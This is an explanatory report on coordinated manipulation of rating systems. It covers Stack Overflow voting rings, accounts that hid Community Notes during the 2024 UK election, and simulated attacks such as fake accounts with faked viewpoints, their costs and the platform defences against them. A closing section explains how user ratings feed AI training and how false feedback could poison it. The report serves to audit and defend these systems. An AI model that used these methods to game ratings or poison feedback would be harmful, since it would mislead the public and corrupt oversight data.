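Researchers who want to study voting rings have even less to work with than moderators, because the site's public data don't show who cast a vote. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked instead at who answered whose questions. Ring members need posts to vote on, and users had described rings whose members answered one another's questions within minutes and then accepted the answers. (The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted.)

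The search had four steps:

1. Find every pair of users who had each answered at least one of the other's questions. In data from September 2018, this gave 21,072 users and 50,331 answers.
2. Draw a network of these users, with a link for each answer.
3. Divide the network into communities with the Louvain algorithm. It starts with each user alone and moves users between groups for as long as this raises a score called modularity.
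4. Keep the communities with no links to outsiders, and flag those that also showed a further sign of a ring.

Modularity is high when people in the same group have more links with each other than expected by chance. The expected number between two users is k₁ × k₂ ÷ 2m, where k₁ and k₂ are their total numbers of links and m is the number of links in the whole network. If two users have 13 links with each other and none with anyone else, in a network of 50,331 links, the expected number is 13 × 13 ÷ 100,662, or about 0.002. They have far more links than that, so the algorithm will put them in the same group.

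To check the results, the researchers read the flagged users' public reputation histories. They counted a user as a probable fraud if the history contained a "voting corrected" or "User was removed" entry. The table gives the results for four of the signs they tried. Precision and recall treat all these probable frauds as actual frauds, and recall covers only the users the researchers checked.

| Sign, within an isolated community | Users checked | Precision | Recall |
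|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 answers, all within 24 hours of the question | 111 | 73% | 89% |
| At least 10 answers, all accepted | 64 | 69% | 81% |
| Very similar questions | 81 | 41% | 77% |
| Very similar questions and very similar answers | 16 | 62% | 50% |

Of the signs the researchers used to flag communities, fast answers worked best and similar questions worked worst. In 20 of the 37 communities flagged for fast answers, every member had lost points, and in another 10, at least one member had. In 80% of those 30 communities, Stack Overflow took points from a member while the community was still active.

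The researchers also tried a method that ignores communities and flags anybody whose reputation grows unusually fast. Active users gained about 15 points on average in the three months between one data set and the next. Among the users checked who gained more than 130 times that average, 87% had an entry showing lost points. The two methods did not flag any of the same users in the evaluation.

### What the ring results are worth

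The validation has a serious weakness. A "User was removed" entry means that someone who had voted for the author no longer has an account. That person may have voted fraudulently, but may also have asked the site to delete the account, and the author may not know them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some deletions are voluntary, so they write of "probable" frauds, but they treat voluntary deletions as rare.

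This matters most for the method based on fast growth, because people with more votes have more to lose. A gain of 130 times the average is about 2,000 points in three months, or slightly over two upvotes a day, which a good programmer with many popular answers could easily earn. The probable frauds this method found had 19,190 points on average, equivalent to about 1,900 upvotes. If one voter in a thousand later left the site, an honest author with 1,900 upvotes from different people would have an 85% chance of at least one removal, which is very close to the method's reported precision of 87%.

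Two other results fit this innocent explanation. The supposed frauds had lost only 147 points on average, less than 1% of their reputation, and they had about twice as much reputation as the flagged users without an entry. The researchers suggest that the users with more reputation were older or more aggressive frauds, but an honest user with twice as many votes would also be more likely to have lost one.

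The evidence for the community method is better. Judging by the published scores, the researchers compared the 111 users in fast-answering communities with about 80 unflagged users, of whom roughly 10 had lost points. The flagged users were therefore about six times as likely to have lost points. Part of this gap may reflect how many votes the users had received, but an isolated group that answers its own questions quickly seems worth a moderator's time.

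The recall figures are much too high, however. If one in eight unflagged users across the whole network had lost points, that would be about 2,600 users. The 81 correctly flagged users would then be about 3% of all those who lost points, not 89%. Most of the other 97% may have done nothing wrong, since they could also have lost points because people who voted for them left.

Even a perfect match with the reputation histories would only show that the method agrees with the site's own secret checks. A ring that neither had caught would count as innocent. The worst offenders are missing because the site removes banned users and their posts from its data. The researchers think the flagged users who kept all their points may be frauds whom the site missed, and recommend that it use their method alongside its own. They also allow that the site may have had more information and cleared those users.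 The second explanation seems at least as likely, since the site can see who voted for whom. Two honest colleagues who work with an obscure tool might well answer only each other's questions, and do so the same day.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Stack Overflow (2025) announced in November that it had opened voting to everyone. New users can now cast "free votes" before they reach the usual 15 or 125 points. The company hopes that people who take part early will come back. But the old minimums also made sockpuppets more trouble to use, as the moderator in MDMarra's case pointed out. To the extent that free votes count like ordinary ones, a new account is useful to a puppetmaster immediately. The anti-spam tool that the company launched at about the same time removes repetitive posts, not votes.

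On 19 February 2026, Stack Overflow opened an experiment with opinion-based questions to all users, after years of insisting on questions with a single right answer (Stack Overflow, 2026). Readers can often expose a wrong answer about code by running it, which limits what a voting ring can achieve, but they can't test a recommendation this way. People with the same tastes will also tend to vote for the same authors, so honest voting on these questions may look more coordinated.

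Stack Overflow users posted 207,000 questions in March 2014 but only 1,304 in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), which attributes the decline to AI assistants and the site's strict moderation. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply that predictions of its demise confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. Votes may not have fallen as steeply as questions, because readers can still vote on more than 24 million older questions. But 1,304 questions a month leave very few new posts on each programming subject, so a statistical test on new posts would face the same difficulty as on a small site.

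Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow began a public test of a version for AI coding agents in June 2026. The agents can look up known solutions and contribute new ones. To keep out false solutions, the system has several agents verify an entry and links contributions to reputation through users' sign-in accounts. Anyone who had gained reputation by fraud would then have a new use for it. Verification by several agents is also less reliable if they run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake without colluding.

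## Community Notes and the accounts that hid notes in the 2024 UK election

X publishes the ratings behind Community Notes under pseudonyms, along with the code that scores the notes, whereas Stack Overflow hides who cast each vote. Outsiders can therefore look for accounts on X with matching rating patterns. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reports finding five accounts that worked together to remove notes from Conservative Party posts during the 2024 British election campaign.

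### From a proposed note to a displayed one

A note is usually a sentence or two of context with a link to a source. Volunteers who write notes need an X account at least six months old and a verified phone number, and must first spend some time rating other people's notes. AI programs have also written notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI writer run by X's own team produced 52% of the notes that went on display in June 2026. Contributors' ratings still decide which notes appear.

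Contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A new note starts with the status "needs more ratings", and ordinary users can't see it. The software recalculates scores every hour and can change the status to "helpful", which makes the note public, or to "not helpful". According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset paper, the software leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes. It stabilises a note's status after two weeks. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for display at about ten ratings.

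Most notes never appear on posts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford and X's team, counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. Only 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful", while the rest still needed more ratings.

### How the score allows for viewpoint

Community Notes relies on a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. At both X and Meta, its core is matrix factorisation, a technique that became famous for predicting which films people would like. It gives every rater and every note a few numbers, and adjusts them until they predict the known ratings as closely as possible. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model is:

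predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The first two terms account for how generously people rate in general and how generously this rater does. The rater factor places the rater on the main line of disagreement among contributors. The software infers these positions from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics, so two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up far apart. The note factor measures how much more the note appeals to one end of that line than to the other. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X displays a note if its intercept is above about 0.40.

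Suppose the global average and each rater's leniency are 0.17, or 0.34 together. Five raters have a factor of −0.5 and five have +0.5. If only the second group finds a note helpful, the numbers that fit best satisfy two equations, where *i* is the note intercept and *f* the note factor:

- 0.34 + *i* + 0.5*f* = 1
- 0.34 + *i* − 0.5*f* = 0

Adding the equations gives *i* = 0.16, and subtracting them gives *f* = 1. The model attributes the support to viewpoint, so the note stays hidden. If all ten raters rate the note "helpful", *f* is 0 and *i* is 0.66, so the note appears.

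A crowd of like-minded people can't push a note onto a post just by outnumbering everyone else. With fifty supporters at +0.5 and five opponents at −0.5, the equations are the same and the intercept is still 0.16, although 91% of the raters found the note helpful.

But they may be able to take one down. Suppose all ten raters have approved the note, and five more at +0.5 rate it "not helpful". The average rating on their side falls to 0.5 and the intercept to 0.41. A sixth "not helpful" rating lowers the intercept to 0.39, and the note disappears. If fifty raters on each side had approved the note, the same six ratings would only lower the intercept to 0.61. A few accounts can still hide a note with a hundred ratings if one side is already divided. If all fifty raters on one side approve and the other fifty split evenly, the intercept is 0.41, and five more "not helpful" ratings from the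 divided side are enough to hide the note.

These calculations ignore regularisation, a penalty on large values that limits how much a few ratings can sway the model. The penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the factors, so the model tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint. Including it would lower the intercepts here and shift the exact tipping points. X also supplements the model with safeguards against coordinated rating.

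### Five accounts and 84 posts

Indicator's investigation covers 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates. Its evidence against the five accounts is that they regularly added "No Note Needed" notes to posts they wanted to protect, sometimes in exactly the same words. As a group, they also rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts "not helpful". Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

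Contributors use a "No Note Needed" note to tell each other that a post isn't misleading, and X never displays it to the public. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of how people check claims on X, examined the August 2026 scoring code and found that both rules for displaying notes apply only to notes written to say a post is misleading. The accounts could therefore use "No Note Needed" notes to argue with other raters, while their "not helpful" ratings counted directly against the corrections.

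Indicator found that notes disappeared from the 84 posts at a higher rate than usual, and concluded that the group appeared to have caused this. It says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. It also acknowledges that the group did not always succeed and that its arguments against notes were not always wrong.

Nobody has established who organised the group. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not answer Indicator's questions before publication, and the public ratings do little to identify the organiser. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) reproduces a rating from 26 June 2024, on a note accusing the Conservative press office of posing as a fact-checking service. It shows the rating, the time to the second and a 64-character code for the rater. An investigator can use that code to find the rater's other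 ratings, but can't see an IP address or a real name. The five accounts could be one person's sockpuppets, five friends, or party workers following instructions.

### How often displayed notes disappear anyway

Judging the effect of the five accounts requires knowing how many notes would have disappeared without them. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings. Of the 43,782 notes that X had displayed, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status. The displayed notes were on posts from December 2022 to 10 June 2024, so they cover only the first weeks of the British campaign.

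In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) got a lower figure by counting posts instead of notes and following each post for only 48 hours after its first "helpful" note. At least one further change of status occurred on 20.6% of the posts. Notes that lost their status typically did so 15.5 hours after gaining it, and 65.9% of all views of the affected posts came while a note was up.

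Suppose each of the 84 Conservative posts had one displayed note. At the usual rate of 30.2%, about 25 of the notes would disappear. If the notes were independent, the chance of losing 34 or more would be about 3%, so a loss that large would look suspicious.

But the average rate may be wrong for these posts. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of a note disappearing were about 18% higher on political posts and 22% higher on posts by verified users, but 16% lower on posts by right-leaning authors. Adjusting the average for all three raises the expected rate to about 35%, and the chance of losing 34 or more notes to roughly one in six. This adjustment is crude. The average already includes many political posts and verified users, which makes 35% too high, but notes also disappear more often on posts by older accounts and those with many followers, and a prime minister's account is probably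 both old and widely followed. The losses would also not be independent if the same partisans rated many of the 84 posts, as they may have. A fairer comparison would be with notes on Labour candidates' posts from the same weeks.

The ordinary rate may also reflect other, undiscovered campaigns. If so, comparing the 84 posts with it would make the five accounts look less effective than they were.

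### What happens when a note appears

A spontaneous backlash could cause similar losses, because a note's opponents also see it once it goes on display. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before display with the four hours after and found that ratings immediately rose by 39.3%. The rise was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that lasted.

Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for the notes that disappeared, which gained more net upvotes than the notes that lasted. Unlike majority voting, a bridging algorithm gives little weight to more support from the same side. The researchers used past ratings to identify raters who usually agreed or disagreed with a note's author. After a note was displayed, those who usually agreed became more supportive and those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared.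 The usual opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours.

When Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring without the opponents' ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that partisan or strategic rating explains the losses better than poor quality does. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because leaving out the people most likely to object will usually raise a score, whether they object from prejudice or for good reasons. The opponents also became more hostile to notes that cited high-quality sources, which supports the researchers' conclusion, although a well-sourced note can still be unnecessary.

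The study shows that backlash is common enough to be a serious alternative explanation for the British losses. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation, so the study can't be used to estimate how often coordination is responsible.

### A campaign or a backlash?

The 97% figure is good evidence that the accounts were partisan, but not that they coordinated. In Selvam and colleagues' data, 37.2% of all ratings were "not helpful". If five unconnected people each gave that rating at random at that rate, all five would reject a given note only about 0.7% of the time. But five committed Conservatives might each reject 90% of the corrections to their party's posts, and all five would then reject the same one 59% of the time without coordinating.

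Conservative supporters had also complained publicly about the notes. The London Economic's *Tories upset over bombardment of community notes* reported in January 2024 that two-thirds of Sunak's posts in one week had received notes, and that the newspaper Conservative Post had asked X's owner, Elon Musk, for help. Some readers of such complaints may well have decided on their own to vote against notes.

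"No Note Needed" ("NNN") notes were also common. In 2024, contributors wrote 250,197 notes saying that a post was not misleading, about 24% of that year's total, according to *Fact-check?*. Contributors also disagreed about other election posts. Hasan, writing for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, describes a false claim that the regulator Ofcom was investigating Channel 4 News. Some contributors corrected the claim, others wrote "NNN", and X displayed no note.

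Ordinary disagreement among raters can block accurate notes, even when many are submitted. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts falsely claimed that a late count of 24,000 ballots had given no votes to the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that people and AI programs submitted over 50 notes correcting the claim. None reached consensus, and the author says a shortage of ratings was not the reason.

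The repeated wording is better evidence of coordination, though its strength depends on how long and unusual the wording was. Many strangers will write "NNN, not misleading", but they are unlikely to produce the same detailed argument independently. One contributor could still have copied another without coordinating, and people who care only about elections may be active only during them. But some coordination is more likely than five strangers happening to protect the same party's posts, write identical notes and reject nearly every correction. It is less certain that the group caused the unusually high losses. Indicator cites Indiana University simulations in which a small minority of raters could suppress targeted notes. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for these 84 posts.

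Researchers could test this more directly by removing the five accounts' ratings, rescoring the notes, and counting how many notes would have stayed up. If thirty notes had disappeared and only four returned, other raters would have been responsible for most of the losses. The test would miss anyone the "No Note Needed" notes had persuaded and any ratings deleted before the researchers downloaded the data.

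Direct evidence of recruitment leaves much less doubt about coordination, but it doesn't show whether the coordination worked. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts "not helpful". The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note lost its "helpful" status after about 24 hours. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. But nearly a third of displayed notes disappear, often within a day, so this one might have disappeared without the appeal.

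Steve Nowottny, the editor of the British fact-checking site Full Fact, told Indicator that partisan opposition could hide useful notes "whether coordinated or not". Coordination hardly matters to someone reading a misleading post, but it matters much more to X, because suspending accounts merely for rejecting corrections to one party's posts would punish people for their opinions.

### Why outsiders can't repeat the investigation at Meta

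Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, but it publishes far less about the results than X does. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 displayed notes from the month before the November 2026 midterm elections and classified 1,669 of them as about US politics. This was possible only because a public dashboard, which lists about 40 notes, draws on a data feed that appears to contain every note rated helpful in the previous 24 hours.

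The feed omits notes that never appeared, and Meta doesn't publish the ratings. An outsider who saves the feed every day can see which notes appeared, but can't find five accounts that rejected 97% of the corrections to one party's posts. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board said the company had promised data "on par" with X's, which the board took to include each note's ratings and status history. In November, Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis what it planned to share.

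## Two tests of Community Notes against coordinated raters

Two research teams have simulated attacks on the Community Notes scoring software to study how many accounts it would take to manipulate the system. A team at Indiana University looked mainly at hiding good notes, while a team from Stanford and X looked mainly at getting bad notes displayed. The simulations don't measure how often attacks succeed on the live site.

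### A simulation in which the right answers are known

On the real site, nobody knows for certain how helpful a note is or which raters are sincere. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated notes and raters for which both were known. They gave every note a true helpfulness and a political slant, and every rater a leniency and a viewpoint. They generated ratings from these numbers, ran X's open-source code on the ratings alone, and compared its decisions with the true values.

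Each simulated data set had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, about 92 per note. The researchers copied X's distribution of ratings across notes and raters, and tuned the model until about 60% of ratings were "helpful", as on X. A note deserved to be shown if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its slant was not too strong.

The *suppression rate* is the share of helpful notes that the software fails to display, and the *pollution rate* is the share of displayed notes that are unhelpful. If 150 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the software displays 90 of those and 60 of the others, both rates are 40%. But it has displayed only 7% of the 850 unhelpful notes, so a platform that published just that figure would seem to be doing well.

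The error rates were high even when every rater was honest. Truong and colleagues report that, with realistic numbers of ratings, the software suppressed more than 40% of the helpful notes, although they also give a range of 30 to 40% for the mildest conditions. Suppression passed 80% when raters differed widely in leniency, and pollution approached 80% when the notes were highly polarised. In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the software suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful notes.

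Research on real ratings supports a similar conclusion. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 135 million ratings alongside data on political positions in 13 countries. They conclude that the system's design can leave divisive posts without a note even when nobody is attacking it.

### How many bad raters it takes

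Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who vote honestly on most notes but reverse their votes on notes that deserve display. Indiscriminate bad raters do this to every such note, without coordinating. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, suppression and pollution both reached 100%. When they reversed their votes only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

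Coordinated bad raters attacked only the helpful notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they hid every note they targeted. The share of that side's notes on display fell from around 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected.

Attackers had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to hide 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate their own side's notes or the other side's. Polarisation made the attack easier, and either preference generally did too.

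About 1.15 million people had rated notes on the real site by June 2025, so 5% would be some 58,000 accounts and 20% about 231,000. But the simulation spread its bad raters evenly over all the notes, while a real group can concentrate on a few. On a note with 25 ratings, five accounts supply 20% of them, which is presumably why Indicator saw a parallel with its five British accounts. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because Truong and colleagues did not simulate a small group that picks its targets.

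The simulated bad raters also had an unrealistic advantage, because they knew each note's true helpfulness exactly. Honest raters in the simulation responded almost identically to a note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 and one at 0.41. A bad rater supported the first and attacked the second, so the worse note could easily get the higher score.

This makes the 100% pollution figure less alarming than it sounds. Under the study's settings, the notes that deserved display had an average true helpfulness of about 0.75. When a quarter of the raters were coordinated attackers, the targeted notes that still appeared averaged about 0.34, which is 55% lower. That put them only just below the study's cutoff for bad notes. The suppression result is more worrying because the attackers hid notes that were far above the cutoff.

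### Why the filter for unreliable raters fails

To exclude unreliable raters, the software drops a person's ratings unless at least two-thirds of them match the outcomes the algorithm reaches. This filter removes nearly all bad raters when they are scarce. But once indiscriminate bad raters make up about 12% of raters, they influence the outcomes so much that their own ratings start to look accurate, and the filter stops removing them.

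Even when the filter caught a good proportion of the coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest. This is probably because a coordinated rater votes honestly most of the time. In the simulation, about 38% of notes were helpful enough to attack, and half of those were on the targeted side, so a coordinated rater voted dishonestly on only about a fifth of notes. Such a rater is hard to tell apart from a sincere person who often disagrees with the majority.

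In one of Truong and colleagues' tests, switching the filter off hardly changed the results. This casts doubt on their view that the filter is to blame for the collapse. The filter can't have been giving much protection, so repairing it may not be enough.

They suggest looking instead for raters who undervalue notes that X has displayed, or for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that appear. Using the second signal requires sorting the notes by side, but the software's own estimates of slant become unreliable during an attack. The share could also fall for an innocent reason, such as one party's supporters writing a lot of bad notes that week.

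The study tests only the core of the system. According to the team's code page, osome-iu's *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*, the simulated notes have no text, so the software can't sort them by topic. They also lack the tags that raters can attach to explain a vote, which X uses to catch abusive notes. The 12% and 20% thresholds are therefore estimates for a simplified version of Community Notes, and the full system may resist manipulation better.

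### Accounts that only appear to disagree

The second study examines a more sophisticated attack. Selvam and colleagues presented the study in July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X, and a fifth had interned there. The team had better access to the system's designers than most critics have, but also an interest in showing that X had dealt with the problem.

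X infers each rater's position from past ratings, and the attack exploits this. An account that has always rated like a conservative counts as a conservative, whoever runs it. One person could therefore run some accounts with left-wing records and others with right-wing records, and have them all approve the same note. The algorithm cannot distinguish this from real agreement across the political divide. Selvam and colleagues call it "synthetic consensus".

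To test whether this was feasible, they simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. The accounts' target positions were spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 on the main line of disagreement, a range that includes most real raters. The accounts ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4.

Such accounts are very useful to an attacker. In the earlier example of ten raters split along political lines, the note intercept stayed at 0.16 however many like-minded supporters joined in. But if five fake accounts at −0.5 rate the note "helpful", the average rating on that side rises from 0 to 0.5 and the intercept to 0.41, just above the display threshold. (This again leaves out the penalty on large values, which would make the note harder to move.)

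### How many notes a few ratings could push onto display

Selvam and colleagues next took real notes less than two weeks old from X's data for January 2025. For each note, they found the single extra rating that would raise its intercept most, added it, recalculated, and repeated this until the note passed the threshold. The number of ratings they had to add measures how well the note resists manipulation.

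The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten fake accounts. In the middle column, the fake accounts have the positions that the simulated accounts reached. In the last column, they can have any position in the range found among real raters.

| Notes with an intercept below | Positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X rates them "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
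| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could be manipulated this way, but 7.0% seems a better estimate because the researchers did not show that fake accounts can reach the widest positions. Nearly all the notes that could be manipulated were just below the median. The attack was almost useless on the worst notes, which is reassuring because it means a handful of accounts can't get just any note displayed.

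"Lower-quality" also means only that the note had a low score, and the study didn't check which notes were true. Many accurate notes have low scores because one side dislikes them, and if Truong and colleagues are right about suppression, some of the notes an attacker could get displayed should be shown anyway.

The ten ratings in Selvam and colleagues' study are for changing the status of one note, while the 5 to 20% of all raters in Truong and colleagues' study is for hiding nearly all of one side's helpful notes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The average note in the January 2025 data had about 69 ratings, and nine more would make up 12% of the new total.

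Selvam and colleagues found that the same method also works in reverse, with a handful of hostile ratings able to take down many notes that were on display. X gives displayed notes a little protection, because in some cases a note disappears only if its intercept falls below 0.39 rather than 0.40. If many raters attach critical tags to a note, for example to complain about its sources, X raises the required intercept to 0.50. This keeps badly sourced notes off the site, but dishonest tags could make a good note easier to remove.

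### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's intercept by more than a "helpful" one would.

To score a note, the software in effect draws a straight line through its ratings. Each rater's position is on the horizontal axis, and their rating, adjusted for leniency, is on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at position zero is the note intercept. When all the raters are on one side of zero, the software must extend the line to reach zero, so a small change in slope can noticeably change the intercept.

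Suppose 69 raters, all with a viewpoint score of −0.5, find a note helpful. With X's usual penalties on large values, the note's intercept is about 0.28. The software attributes much of the support to the raters' shared viewpoint, so the predicted rating falls as the viewpoint score moves from −0.5 to zero. Then a rater further out on the same side, at −1, rates the note "not helpful". If the note's appeal were political, that person should have liked it more than the others did. The software therefore attributes less of the support to politics and more to the note itself, and the intercept rises to about 0.33. A "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.29.

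Selvam and colleagues consider this undesirable, and it is certainly unfair to a rater who sincerely dislikes the note. But it probably gives attackers little opportunity, because it occurs only when raters are tightly clustered on one side, and X also requires some support from the other side before it displays a note.

### What an attack would cost

The researchers estimate that manipulating one note could cost $30.50. Each account needs a verified phone number, at about $3 a month, so ten accounts cost $30. Ten ratings add 50 cents, at about 5 cents each for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage.

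This estimate is too low for an attacker starting from nothing. The ten accounts also need earlier ratings, which would add $50 at 100 ratings per account. If the attacker also paid for all ten phone numbers for the six months before new accounts can take part, the numbers would cost $180 instead of $30, and the total would be $230.50. But an attacker who used the accounts on many notes would pay less per note.

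Even $230 is trivial for a political campaign, so the exact figure doesn't matter much. The cost model is more useful for comparing defences. Accounts make up nearly all of the cost, so a defence that forces the attacker to use more accounts raises the attack's cost far more than one that slows down each vote. Stricter identity checks would make each account more expensive, but they would also keep out honest contributors. A higher threshold for display would require more fake ratings, but it would also hide more good notes, and the system already hides most of them.

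X could also have the algorithm place raters along several lines of disagreement instead of one, which would make diversity harder to fake. Selvam and colleagues worry that the extra lines might capture writing style or sense of humour. The algorithm would then reward a note for agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't.

### X's safeguards and what each one catches

X uses several checks in addition to the basic score. Correlated-rater detection, which searches for accounts with unusually similar rating patterns, fits this attack best. X can drop those accounts' ratings, or rescore notes without them and see which scores change a lot. The check becomes more effective the more often a group acts together. Ten accounts form 45 pairs, and every note they all promote adds another match to each pair. If the accounts have faked their diversity, those matches should look especially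 odd, because accounts that disagree about most notes keep agreeing about the same few.

Social Media Today quotes X as announcing that it had extended this detection to coordination between a note's writer and its raters. But a group that acts together only once leaves little to detect. Honest people with the same interests can also produce similar records.

A second check rescores each note without the most active 0.1% of raters, which would be about 1,150 people on the June 2025 figures. If the new score is too low, the note has to collect more ratings before X displays it. The check catches accounts that an attacker has used heavily but misses those that rate only occasionally. It also excludes the most dedicated honest volunteers, but the penalty is mild because their notes and ratings still count in the main score.

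X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the main line of disagreement. This stops an ordinary partisan crowd and would block the note in the example with 69 like-minded raters. It does little against accounts with faked positions, because the attacker has already arranged support from both sides.

X's documentation, as updated in March 2025, describes another safeguard, a model that predicts whether a note will soon lose its "helpful" status. If so, X can hold the note back for up to three hours while more people rate it. The signals include bursts of ratings and the reception of other notes on the same post. X allows the model to delay as many as 60% of the notes that go on to keep their "helpful" status. That error rate would be far too high for suspending accounts, but it may be acceptable for a short delay. In the meantime, readers may see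 a misleading post without the note.

Even a note that passes all these checks may not last. Selvam and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to keep outvoting the new raters who arrive once the note is displayed. But Chuai and colleagues found a partisan backlash, so those raters may remove good notes as well as bad ones.

### Comparing the score with solicited ratings

Most of these safeguards let contributors choose which notes they rate, so an attacker can send every account to the same note. Selvam and colleagues' main proposal is to compare a note's score with the score it would get from raters the platform chose.

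If only a random 1% of raters could vote on each note, an attacker would need around 1,000 accounts instead of ten to cast ten votes. This would raise the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. Even with 1,000 accounts, there is a 46% chance that fewer than ten would be eligible to vote.

A strict rule like this would also exclude 99% of honest raters, and notes already get too few ratings. X therefore adopted a milder version. Everyone can still rate any note, but X also calculates a second score from solicited ratings, which contributors give in response to a notification or a feed of notes that need help. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. In the example with five fake accounts, the overall intercept was 0.41. If X had solicited ratings from the ten real people and none of the fake accounts, the second intercept would be 0.16, and the gap would reveal the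 attack.

This seems the most promising of the defences because it doesn't depend on recognising the fake accounts. It would work equally well against sockpuppets, a voting ring or recruits from a Telegram channel, as long as X had not happened to ask many of them for ratings. But the 1% is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't give the proportion of ratings that X solicits. Nor does it report how many simulated attacks the filter stopped or how many good notes it blocked. People who answer a notification may also differ from those who find a note themselves. On a post about an obscure medical treatment, for instance, those who seek out the note may know more.

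The filter can stop a note from appearing, but it does nothing to restore a note that hostile raters have removed, which Indicator believes happened in Britain. X could presumably reverse the comparison and investigate notes that get much better ratings from solicited raters than from raters overall, though sincere opponents who sought out the note could also cause such a gap.

### Whether open data help attackers more than auditors

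An attacker can use the code and ratings that X publishes for auditors to estimate where accounts stand and which notes are close to the threshold. X releases the ratings 48 hours late, which makes this harder but not impossible. Selvam and colleagues see no way to make these estimates harder without making the system less transparent.

Auditors, including both research teams and Indicator, depend on the data even more. The research organisation ISD likewise said, in a comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), that it could analyse Community Notes only because of this openness. X began using the solicited-ratings filter before the Stanford study came out and released the code, so other researchers can look for weaknesses in the filter.

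Keeping the data open seems worth the risk. Closing it would make it harder for attackers to position their accounts precisely, but a few friends with sincere and different rating histories wouldn't need the data, and outsiders would have almost no chance of catching them. Outsiders are already in roughly this position with Meta and TikTok. Truong and colleagues report that TikTok uses the same core algorithm as X but gives researchers no access to its data or code.

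## False and hostile feedback given to AI systems

Unlike X, AI developers keep their users' ratings and corrections private, so outsiders would have almost no way to detect a coordinated campaign of false corrections. Nobody has publicly documented one against a current AI model. The evidence comes from developers' accounts of how they use feedback, a failure at OpenAI that involved no attack, a 2016 attack on an early chatbot, and experiments.

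### How ratings and conversations enter training

OpenAI trains its models on material from the public internet, partner companies, and people, including users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. It may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It does not train on business customers' data by default, so the easiest way to supply false feedback is through a personal account.

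ChatGPT's memory settings are separate from its training settings, so ChatGPT may remember a correction for one user even if OpenAI never trains on it.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out similar rules for its Claude models. Users of its consumer products choose whether to allow training on their chats. When they rate a response, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic unlinks each rating from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but probably makes it harder to notice that one person has submitted a hundred ratings in favour of the same false claim. Neither company explains on these pages how it looks for coordinated ratings.

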